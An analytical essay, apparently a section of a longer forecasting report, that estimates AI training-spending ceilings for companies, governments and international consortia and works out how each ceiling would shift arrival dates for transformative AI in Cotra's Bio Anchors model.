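Vaniver and Cotra therefore disagreed mainly about the fraction of output that could be spent. Vaniver kept it near 1% when he enlarged the base, but Cotra didn't keep it that high. Her caution seems justified, because a company that sells worldwide can't draw on world output the way a government draws on its own economy. World output is a natural base for a consortium that includes most large economies, but its members would have to agree.

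### How large a discount cancels the larger base

The world economy is about two doublings larger than the US economy. Epoch AI's figure for world output in 2023 is $117 trillion, which would grow to about $135 trillion in 2026 at 5% a year, or 4.1 times US GDP. Three doublings is too many because it would require world output to be eight times US GDP.

The table shows 1% of each base and the discount that reduces it to $330 billion, or 1% of US GDP. The alliance in the table is the United States plus the countries in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, which suggests that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea pool the costs of AI development. The table uses an assumed combined GDP of $40 trillion for those countries.

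| Base | Yearly output | 1% of it | Discount that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $33 trillion | $330 billion | 0% |
| United States and its allies | $73 trillion | $730 billion | 55% |
| World without China | $115 trillion | $1,150 billion | 71% |
| World | $135 trillion | $1,350 billion | 76% |
| Three doublings of US GDP | $264 trillion | $2,640 billion | 87.5% |

If every member would commit the same fraction, the break-even discount is 1 minus the largest member's share of the base. Four equally rich companies would benefit from pooling unless they lost more than 75% of the money to poor coordination. A state that contributed two-thirds of a project's money would be better off alone if the discount were above one-third. Pooling is therefore most useful to members of similar size.

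Some models assume perfect coordination and so apply no discount. In Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, a single planner decides how much the economy invests in AI and how to divide the computing power. This simplifies the economics, but a forecaster modeling a real consortium has to add a discount.

### What European projects suggest about the discount

Europe has the most experience with shared public computing for AI. According to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*, the EU planned in February 2025 to spend €20 billion equipping AI computing centers that it would run in partnership with companies. That is 0.11% of the EU's annual output, if output is about €18 trillion. The Artemis moon program, a national project with no urgent threat behind it, costs about 0.3% of one year's US GDP. By this comparison, the EU members planned to spend 63% less, as a share of output,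 than a single nation would.

A shared pool also tends to serve many users. The Decoder reports that the new centers would be open to all companies. In June 2026, the European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium to build a language model covering all 24 official EU languages. According to *Sovereign Compute*, the Commission awarded EUROPA up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing network, for one year, possibly the largest grant of its kind to a European AI project. OpenAI used about 7% of its 2024 computing budget for the final training runs of its released models. EUROPA's share is at most just over a third of that, and it also has to cover any experiments.

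If both losses affected the same project, the combined discount would be 87%. The plausible range is therefore about 60% to 90%, which includes the 76% discount that would cancel the advantage of using world GDP instead of US GDP. This supports Cotra's decision to use US GDP. Both comparisons are imperfect, however, because EuroHPC also serves other kinds of research and the EU was not trying to build transformative AI.

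A serious threat could make consortium members more willing to cooperate. Leicht (2026) wrote *The Moonshot* in response to the US government using export controls to force the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. He argues that if the best AI systems give their owners a decisive advantage and allies cannot rely on American ones, any reasonable country would want its own "however high the costs". He had doubted those premises but thinks the evidence for them is growing.

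RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind calls for an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and finds no consistent view of the proposed organisation's form or purpose. Only some versions of it would spend most of their money on one training run.

### Pooling the largest holders' chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025. In H100 equivalents, the medians are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI. The total is 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's share. If OpenAI's true figure is within its 90% interval and the other medians are right, the total is between 3 and 4.5 times OpenAI's share.

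The five largest owners of chips, which by Epoch AI's estimate hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, could gain a similar amount.

| Who pools | Compared with | Gain in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | OpenAI alone | 2 times |
| All five developers | OpenAI alone | 3.5 times |
| The five largest owners | Google alone, with about a quarter of the world's total | 2.8 times |

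The gains for developers and owners overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. All of them assume that every member stops its other work. If the five developers each put 40% of their chips into a joint run, the run would have 2.5 million H100 equivalents, only 1.4 times what OpenAI could use if it stopped everything else.

Pooling is also a one-time gain. At its recent growth rate of fourfold a year, OpenAI would achieve a 3.5-fold gain on its own in 11 months. A consortium that took two years to negotiate would start with less computing power than its largest member could have had by then, unless the other members had kept growing too.

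### Joint ventures that serve one developer

Many AI data centers already have several owners, but this is not pooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors or the data center's builder may own part of a site through a joint venture or a special-purpose company. Some of xAI's data centers have this arrangement, and Hyperion, which Meta is building, will too. OpenAI's Stargate project also relies on other companies, including Oracle, to supply the computing power.

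In these arrangements, several parties provide the money but one developer uses the chips. A company's ceiling already includes such outside money, so adding the partners' budgets would count it twice. In a consortium, by contrast, the members pool chips or money for one training run instead of using them for separate models.

Renting can bring more of the world's chips under one developer's control, but it isn't pooling either, because the developer still pays for whatever it trains on them. SpaceX, for example, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

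### What the proposals would cost

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for an alliance without the United States or China. The proposal, which has contributors from Oxford University's AI governance program, is for "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power but too little for any one of them to keep up with the leading developers. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or researchers in agreed proportions, as CERN's members contribute funding.

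The blueprint projects the cost of the leading training run by starting from Grok 4 and assuming that costs grow 2.4-fold a year. The table also shows the projection with 3.5-fold annual growth, Epoch AI's more recent estimate.

| Year | Leading run, blueprint | Leading run, 3.5-fold growth | Hardware of the leading system, blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
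| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $5.9 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $21 billion | $20.6 billion |

The faster rate triples the cost of the 2028 run. The hardware figures may also be too low. They start from $3 billion in 2025, but Pilz and colleagues valued xAI's Colossus at $7 billion in March of that year. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge much higher forecasts, including one by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield that a run will cost $10 billion to $100 billion by 2030.

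These sums are small compared with the members' economies. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no bridge power could sustain a leading AI program alone without something close to a wartime economy. But a country with a GDP of $4 trillion, about the size of Japan's, would have $32 billion a year if it spent the same share of GDP as the US spent on NASA at its peak. That would pay for the blueprint's leading system of 2028, though perhaps not for the experiments and repeated training runs that a lasting program needs. The alliance may help mainly by reducing the political support each member needs at home.

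Computing power is a tighter limit. The blueprint counts 79,000 H100 equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States, or 6% of its total for the G7 and China. These numbers come from a sample of known systems, so the shares are uncertain. For example, the blueprint puts China's share of world capacity at 15%, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of ownership at just over 5%. If the bridge powers have 6% of the 16 million H100 equivalents operating worldwide, renting that 6% for 120 days would cost about $6.5 billion.

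Abecassis and colleagues expect five new European centers by 2027, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. The Decoder describes four centers with about 100,000 chips, apparently in total, but €20 billion would then come to €200,000 per chip. With 500,000 chips, it would come to a more believable €40,000 per chip. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, the five centers together would have less computing power than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

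The blueprint warns against slow decisions by consensus, short-term funding and reliance on agencies not designed for this work. It recommends a few core sites, with some training spread across borders. That would reduce the discount, but each government would have to accept that much of its money might be spent abroad.

The newest European project is much smaller. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, seven countries launched a non-profit AI laboratory in December 2026 with just over €1 billion for its first phase. Private partners promised €800 million of support over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering providing 100 million chip-hours a year. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, so a run of that size would use the laboratory's whole allowance for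 about two and a half years if its chips were as fast as H100s.

On the same day, eight companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Siemens, committed to joint AI projects, as Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) reports. The French government estimates that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy in the early 2030s. That figure is a forecast of economic benefits rather than spending, and the companies announced no shared training run.

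### A low, middle and high ceiling

| Ceiling | Share of US GDP | Amount in 2026 | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02% | $6.6 billion | Bridge powers pay for the leading run that the blueprint projects for 2028 |
| Middle | 0.3% | $100 billion | Four large companies pool their budgets, or the United States leads an alliance, with a discount of about 60% |
| High | 2% | $675 billion | Most large economies contribute 1% of their output, with a discount of 50% |

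If the project costs 10 times as much as the run, the low ceiling implies a $66 billion project, or about 0.17% of the bridge powers' yearly output if that is $40 trillion. This is already a larger share than the EU has set aside for its AI centers. The run would cost about as much as renting for 120 days all the computing power these countries now seem to have.

For the middle ceiling, suppose four companies could each pay $66 billion for a run, the middle estimate for one company. Together they could pay $264 billion, or $106 billion after a 60% discount. This may be too high, because the companies would raise money from many of the same investors. An alliance of countries with a combined GDP of $73 trillion could pay $219 billion by spending 0.3% of it on a run, or $88 billion after the same discount. The United States could pay about $100 billion alone, so it would have a financial reason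 to join only if the discount were below 55%.

The consortium of government and companies gives a similar result. If the US government spent NASA's peak share of GDP, $264 billion a year, for three years, and the four largest investors added a fifth of their planned 2026 investment each year, the project would cost $1.2 trillion. At a ratio of 10, that would pay for a $123 billion run before any discount. The government's money alone would pay for a $79 billion run, so the partnership allows a larger run only if the discount is below 36%.

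The high ceiling requires better coordination than the European examples suggest, and probably the participation of both the United States and China. With no discount, the ceiling would be about 4% of US GDP, close to what Vaniver had in mind. Either amount would rent far more chips than are currently available. At $2.35 an hour, $675 billion would rent 33 million H100s for a year, about twice as many as were operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

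The discount is the weakest part of these estimates. It comes from two comparisons in one region, and raising it from 60% to 80% would halve the middle ceiling for the companies. The fractions come from national projects, since no group of countries has tried to fund a training run of this size. A forecaster should therefore give a consortium a wide range and a low probability, and should not assume that more members mean a higher ceiling.

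## How far each choice of funder moves arrival dates

With the inputs Cotra used in 2020, a spending ceiling ten times lower delays transformative AI by about three and a half years. There is no delay if the training requirement becomes affordable before spending reaches the lower ceiling, and the delay is shorter if it becomes affordable soon after. The faster growth rates of 2026 cut the delay to about one and a half years. But if algorithmic progress depends on how much the funder spends, the delay is more than five years.

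### The delay rule

Suppose two forecasts differ only in their ceilings, and spending has reached the ceiling in both. From then on, effective compute grows only because hardware gets cheaper, algorithms improve and the ceiling rises with GDP. If these three together double effective compute d times a year, then

effective compute(t) = ceiling × constant × 2^(d × t)

The constant is the same in both forecasts. Setting effective compute equal to the training requirement and solving for t gives each arrival date. Subtracting one date from the other removes both the constant and the requirement:

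delay in years = log₂(higher ceiling ÷ lower ceiling) ÷ d

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two ceilings. In Cotra's model, hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, which adds 0.4 doublings a year. Algorithms that halve the compute requirement every two years add 0.5, and GDP growth of 3% adds 0.04, for a total of about 0.94. At that rate, a ceiling ten times lower (3.3 doublings) delays arrival by 3.5 years, and one four times higher (2 doublings) brings it forward by 2.1 years.

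Two years is the fast end of Cotra's range for algorithmic progress. At the slow end, 3.5 years, d falls to 0.73. A tenfold lower spending ceiling then delays arrival by 4.6 years, and a fourfold higher one brings it forward by 2.7 years.

In Vaniver's comment on world output, two to three extra doublings of the spending ceiling let spending grow for four to six more years. Under the rule, the same doublings bring arrival forward by only 2.1 to 3.2 years, because hardware and algorithms keep improving under the lower ceiling too.

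### Four ceilings on Cotra's spending path

The dates below come from applying the delay rule to Cotra's inputs and do not appear in her report. Those inputs are a $1 billion run in 2025, spending that doubles every two years, and a 1% ceiling that starts at $240 billion and grows by 3% a year. Each of the last three columns shows how far another ceiling moves the date for a requirement that becomes affordable in the given year under the 1% ceiling.

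| Ceiling, share of GDP | Year it binds | Affordable in 2033 | Affordable in 2038 | Affordable in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2035 | No change | 1.4 years later | 3.5 years later |
| 0.4% | 2039 | No change | No change | 1.4 years later |
| 1% | 2042 | 2033 | 2038 | 2050 |
| 4% | 2047 | No change | No change | 2.1 years earlier |

Only the last column shows the full delay from the rule. In 2038, spending has been at the 0.1% ceiling for just three years, so the two forecasts are still close. Raising the ceiling also makes little difference at first. If a requirement becomes affordable in 2043 under the 1% ceiling, removing the ceiling brings the date forward by only three months. For the 2050 requirement, removing it brings the date forward by 2.5 years, not much more than raising it to 4% does.

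The middle estimates for the three funders are close, at 0.2% of GDP for a company and 0.3% for a government or a consortium. By the rule, that difference shifts arrival by about seven months. Moving from Cotra's 1% to the company's 0.2% delays arrival by 2.5 years. Uncertainty about a single company's ceiling has a larger effect, since its low and high estimates of 0.03% and 1% give arrival dates 5.4 years apart.

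### Slower hardware and algorithmic progress

If hardware and algorithms improve more slowly, they take longer to make up for lower spending. The next table uses the 4.1-year halving time for hardware prices that Hadshar inferred from the tournament's superforecasters, and the slow end of Cotra's range for algorithms. Together, these reduce the doublings per year from hardware and algorithms from 0.94 to 0.57. Spending reaches each ceiling in the same year as before because the spending path has not changed.

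| Ceiling, share of GDP | Affordable in 2033 | Affordable in 2038 | Affordable in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No change | 2.4 years later | 5.8 years later |
| 0.4% | No change | No change | 2.3 years later |
| 4% | No change | No change | 3.4 years earlier |

The column headings again give the date under the 1% ceiling, but with slower progress, so they refer to smaller requirements than in the first table. For a fixed FLOP requirement, slower progress moves the date much more than any of these ceilings does. The requirement that was affordable in 2050 is now affordable in 2066.

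Algorithmic progress may also stop. The version of Cotra's model that uses the tournament's forecasts limits the total gain from algorithms after 2025 to between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold, depending on the hypothesis about the training requirement. The limit is a thousandfold for the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the largest weight. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two years, it reaches that limit around the end of 2044. After that, effective compute grows only through cheaper hardware and GDP growth, at 0.44 doublings a year, so a tenfold lower spending ceiling delays arrival by 7.5 years.

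### With the costs and growth rates of 2026

By 2026, hardware and algorithms were improving faster than Cotra expected, so the same difference between ceilings moves arrival dates less. Effective compute doubles 2.2 times a year even when spending stays at its ceiling, assuming a threefold yearly gain from algorithms (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*), a 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) and 3% yearly GDP growth.

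In the table, spending starts at $490 million, the estimated cost of Grok 4 in mid-2025, and grows 3.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure for current runs, about $500 million, and projects that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

| Ceiling, share of GDP | When it binds | Change in any arrival date from 2033 on |
|---|---|---|
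| 0.1% | Late 2028 | 1.5 years later |
| 0.4% | Around the start of 2030 | 7 months later |
| 1% | Late 2030 | None |
| 4% | Late 2031 | 11 months earlier |

Spending reaches all four ceilings before 2033, so changing the funder shifts the arrival date by the same amount whether a requirement becomes affordable in 2033, 2038 or 2050. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year instead, it reaches the 1% ceiling in early 2033, but the delay between any two ceilings is the same once spending has reached both.

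The last row is the least realistic. A run at 4% of GDP in late 2031 would cost about $1.4 trillion, more than the world currently invests in AI chips and data centers in a year. Chip supply would probably limit the run before the spending ceiling did.

The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates a 3.5-fold improvement each year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. Across that interval, a tenfold lower spending ceiling delays arrival by seven months to a little over two years.

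### When the spending path matters more than the ceiling

The spending path affects even the earliest arrival dates, but the ceiling does not. The next table uses Cotra's 2020 inputs again, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Affordable in 2033 | Affordable in 2038 | Affordable in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0.1% instead of 1% | No change | 1.4 years later | 3.5 years later |
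| $300 million run in 2025 instead of $1 billion | 1.2 years later | 1.2 years later | No change |
| Spending doubles every 3 years instead of 2 | 1.1 years later | 1.8 years later | 6 months later |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years instead of 2 | 3.0 years later | 4.9 years later | 5.9 years later |

Modest changes to the spending path mostly affect the early arrival dates, because spending eventually reaches the ceiling. If spending doubles every 8.4 years, the superforecasters' figure, it never reaches the ceiling in this period, so in every column the slow growth delays arrival more than a tenfold lower ceiling does.

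A government could therefore bring arrival forward without raising the ceiling. Suppose that in 2035, when the company path has reached $32 billion, a government immediately starts spending the full 1% of GDP, or $323 billion. The requirement that would have become affordable in 2038 does so about two years earlier. The 2050 requirement is unaffected, because spending would have reached 1% long before then anyway.

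The government would have to build quickly to gain those two years. Epoch AI estimates lead times of one to three years for a very large data center, two to three for a very large power plant, and four to five for a new chip factory. If the larger run could not start until 2038, the company path would already have met the requirement. *GATE* models a similar obstacle as adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly. Doubling the rate of investment more than quadruples these costs.

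Lead times could slow companies too. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the model. Investors uncertain about their returns would rather expand in steps and see the results of each before funding the next, so longer lead times would slow the expansion. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would own a trillion-dollar system around 2030, but with the added lead times Epoch AI expected this around 2035.

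The estimate applies to all of a company's computing power, not to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for one or two more years if companies devoted a larger share of their chips to them. The slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's spending by 2026, when the company planned to triple its computing budget. But some of that money pays for higher prices, and spending on projects already under way is weak evidence about the longest lead times.

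### Tournament forecasts in Cotra's model

The 2022 tournament shows how much a slow spending path can change a forecast. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' values for hardware, spending and algorithms. None of the questions covered the training requirement or the spending ceiling, so the rerun kept Cotra's distribution of requirements and 1% ceiling. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the key questions.

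| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The aggressive row combines the cheapest plausible hardware with the highest plausible spending and algorithmic efficiency, and the conservative row does the opposite. Together they serve as a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate.

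The median arrival date moved by 40 years although the spending ceiling did not change. The doubling time of spending had the largest effect, and the halving time of hardware prices accounted for most of the remaining shift.

A single compute requirement is enough to roughly reproduce the result. With Cotra's inputs and the thousandfold limit on algorithmic progress, one such requirement becomes affordable in 2050. Replacing only her spending path with the superforecasters' $35 million and 8.4-year doubling time delays that date to 2071. Replacing only her halving time for hardware prices with theirs delays it to 2064, and replacing both delays it to about 2090.

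The choice of funder does not change these dates. Even on the superforecasters' most aggressive spending path, which starts at $70 million and doubles every 6.7 years, spending would not reach a ceiling of 0.1% until after 2100.

The results changed little when Hadshar assumed slower algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected algorithms to halve the compute requirement every 1.6 years. Hadshar also tried 2.7 years, because progress on the narrow image task in the question may be easier than progress toward transformative AI. The limit on total algorithmic gains may explain the small difference, since algorithms reach a thousandfold gain by about 2052 with either halving time, long before the median date.

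The superforecasters did not endorse the model's output. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. Their spending forecasts have also proved far too low. The exercise shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs, but 2090 is not a credible arrival date.

Errors in different inputs can cancel. For her own inputs, Hadshar assumed slower spending growth than Cotra but faster algorithmic progress, which halves the compute requirement every 1.3 to 2.3 years. With these inputs, the model gives about a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, slightly more than with Cotra's.

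### Kokotajlo's objection

In a discussion of Hadshar's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, objected that comparisons like this leave out the training requirement, which he argued is both the most subjective input and the one with the largest effect on the result. When he kept Cotra's other inputs but used a distribution for the training requirement that he found reasonable, he got a median of about 2030. A distribution more extreme than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future.

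The delay rule supports his point about scale. Once the ceiling binds, raising the requirement tenfold delays arrival exactly as much as lowering the ceiling tenfold. The ceilings in the tables above differ by a factor of 40, while the medians of Cotra's six hypotheses range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a factor of ten trillion. The choice of ceiling also has no effect on Cotra's path if the requirement becomes affordable by 2030, because even the 0.1% ceiling binds only in 2035.

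Hadshar agreed that the requirement is more subjective and matters more than the other inputs, but replied that how much those inputs matter depends on the distribution a forecaster starts from. They may make a negligible difference for Kokotajlo, but they move the median from 2050 to 2090 for someone who accepts Cotra's distribution. Another participant thought the tournament's inputs would noticeably delay even Kokotajlo's forecast, because they allow almost no growth in spending.

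With the faster spending of 2026, the ceiling could slightly affect Kokotajlo's forecast too. Spending would reach the 0.1% ceiling in late 2028, so a compute requirement that would otherwise become affordable at the start of 2030 would be delayed by about 11 months.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute requirement is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. According to the post, Kokotajlo's main improvement was to replace her biological estimates with his own. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* is more forgiving, arguing that the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model trained on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result.

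The retrospective attributes the error to the growth rates instead, because effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. The AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gives 2040 as the original date and the late 2020s or early 2030s as the updated one. In both accounts, correcting the growth rates moved the forecast by roughly a decade, more than any ceiling in the tables does.

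These positions are compatible, because the requirement sets how far effective compute has to grow and the growth rates set how long that takes.

### If slower spending also slows research

The delay rule assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate whoever pays. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as it does in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a lower spending ceiling delays arrival by more than the rule implies.

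The paper measures an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. In the paper's model, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computation, so if computation grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

With the 2026 figures, computation grows about 5.2-fold a year until spending reaches the ceiling and 1.5-fold a year afterward. On a logarithmic scale, the later rate is about a quarter of the earlier one, so each doubling of the time horizon would take about four times as long.

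The delay rule changes in a simple way. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency in this model depends only on the amount of computation and how fast it grows. Under a tenfold lower ceiling, the funder therefore reaches each capability when its computing power has grown tenfold to make up the difference. The forecaster should leave algorithms out of d:

| Inputs | Delay from a tenfold lower ceiling, algorithms independent of spending | Delay if algorithms depend on computation |
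|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 2026 growth rates | 1.5 years | 5.4 years |

These calculations extend the paper's model, which compares growth paths rather than funders. They assume that the funder relies on its own experiments, but a company with a low ceiling could still benefit from algorithms that other companies publish.

In the paper's projection, delays are longest for the most demanding milestones. AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time is delayed by four years, and AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven. The harder milestone comes later, so more of the growth toward it happens after the slowdown begins.

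The evidence for a constant relationship between computation and time horizon is limited. The paper tested it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms stay nearly the same as the models get larger. One slope fitted both families reasonably well, but the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. If they do shrink, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding researchers' labour to the forecasting model makes little difference. Halving the growth of computation then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

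*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies agreements to restrain AI, assumes that the pace of capability gains depends less strongly on computing power. In its model, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles that pace. Research with a tenth of the computing power would therefore run about 3.2 times slower at a given level of capability.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, which modifies the AI Futures Project's model, reports a larger slowdown. It compares how long two companies take to get from one capability milestone to another. One keeps its computing power constant, and the other loses 90% of it at the first milestone and stays at that level. The second company takes about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

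The delay rule relies on multiplying all past training computation by today's algorithmic efficiency, which the post also criticises for treating old training as if developers had used algorithms that did not yet exist. In the post's model, a better algorithm improves only later training, so a company with less computation also benefits more slowly from each discovery.

That objection matters more for a company that keeps improving the same model than for Cotra's question, which concerns one new training run that can use the latest algorithms from the start. But the post's result is a reason not to treat the delay as a fixed number of years. If computing power stops growing, a tenfold disadvantage causes a longer delay the further apart the milestones are.

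*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, estimates that the computing power of the leading training system grows 3.55-fold a year while budgets rise, but would grow only 1.4-fold a year from cheaper hardware alone. Its author considered a $140 billion system in 2028 barely plausible and a $770 billion system in 2030 implausible unless AI had become far more capable by then. If funding stops growing after 2028, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase in computing power from 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years, until 2050.

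One commenter argued that this overstates the slowdown because chip production would keep expanding and Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, so computing power might still grow about 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. The author replied that removing the margins would be a one-time gain that saves less than three years.

Another commenter thought that if growth in computation slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the systems they already have. A forecaster should therefore not expect capabilities to slow down in the same year that a ceiling binds.

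None of these studies shows that spending will stop growing soon, and Epoch AI thought its growth could continue until 2030.

### Averaging over funders

A forecaster who does not know who will pay can give each funder a probability, run the forecast once for each, and average the results:

P(arrival by year t) = sum over funders of P(funder) × P(arrival by year t if that funder pays)

The next example uses Cotra's 2020 inputs and three equally likely training requirements, which become affordable in 2033, 2038 and 2050 under a 1% ceiling. The ceilings and the funders' probabilities are invented, and the ceilings are much further apart than the middle estimates for the three funders.

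| Funder | Probability | Ceiling | Arrival by 2038 | Arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 60% | 0.1% | 33% | 67% |
| Government | 30% | 1% | 67% | 100% |
| Consortium | 10% | 4% | 67% | 100% |
| Weighted average | | | 47% | 80% |

The weighted average of the three funders' ceilings is 0.76% of GDP, and most of that comes from the unlikely 4% case. With a 0.76% ceiling, the latest of the three requirements becomes affordable in mid-2050, about a year and a half earlier than the late 2051 date from averaging the three funders' dates. A geometric average of the ceilings, 0.29%, gives the same date as averaging the dates, but only if spending reaches the ceiling before arrival in all three cases.

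Both the funder and each funder's ceiling are uncertain, so a simulation should draw the funder first, then a ceiling from that funder's range, and then the other inputs. The spending path should also suit the funder. Giving a government a company's gradual path would leave out the main way a government could affect the earlier dates, which is by increasing spending faster.

In the simple formula, the size of a training run depends only on what the funder can spend at that moment, so the year a government starts paying may not affect the arrival date. Suppose a company's ceiling stays at 0.1% until a government raises it to 1%, and the required compute becomes affordable under the 1% ceiling in 2050. The requirement is then met in 2050 whether the government steps in during 2030 or 2049. If the government steps in during 2052, the requirement is met that year. Forecasters therefore need the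 probability that a government is paying by each date, with enough time allowed to build the hardware. If algorithmic progress depends on spending, an earlier start helps more.

These probabilities should also depend on the training requirement. A company may meet a low requirement before any government decides to act, while a high one leaves governments decades to react to a rival or to a collapse in private investment. Using the same 30% for both cases would give government funding too much weight in the early years, too little in the later ones, or both.
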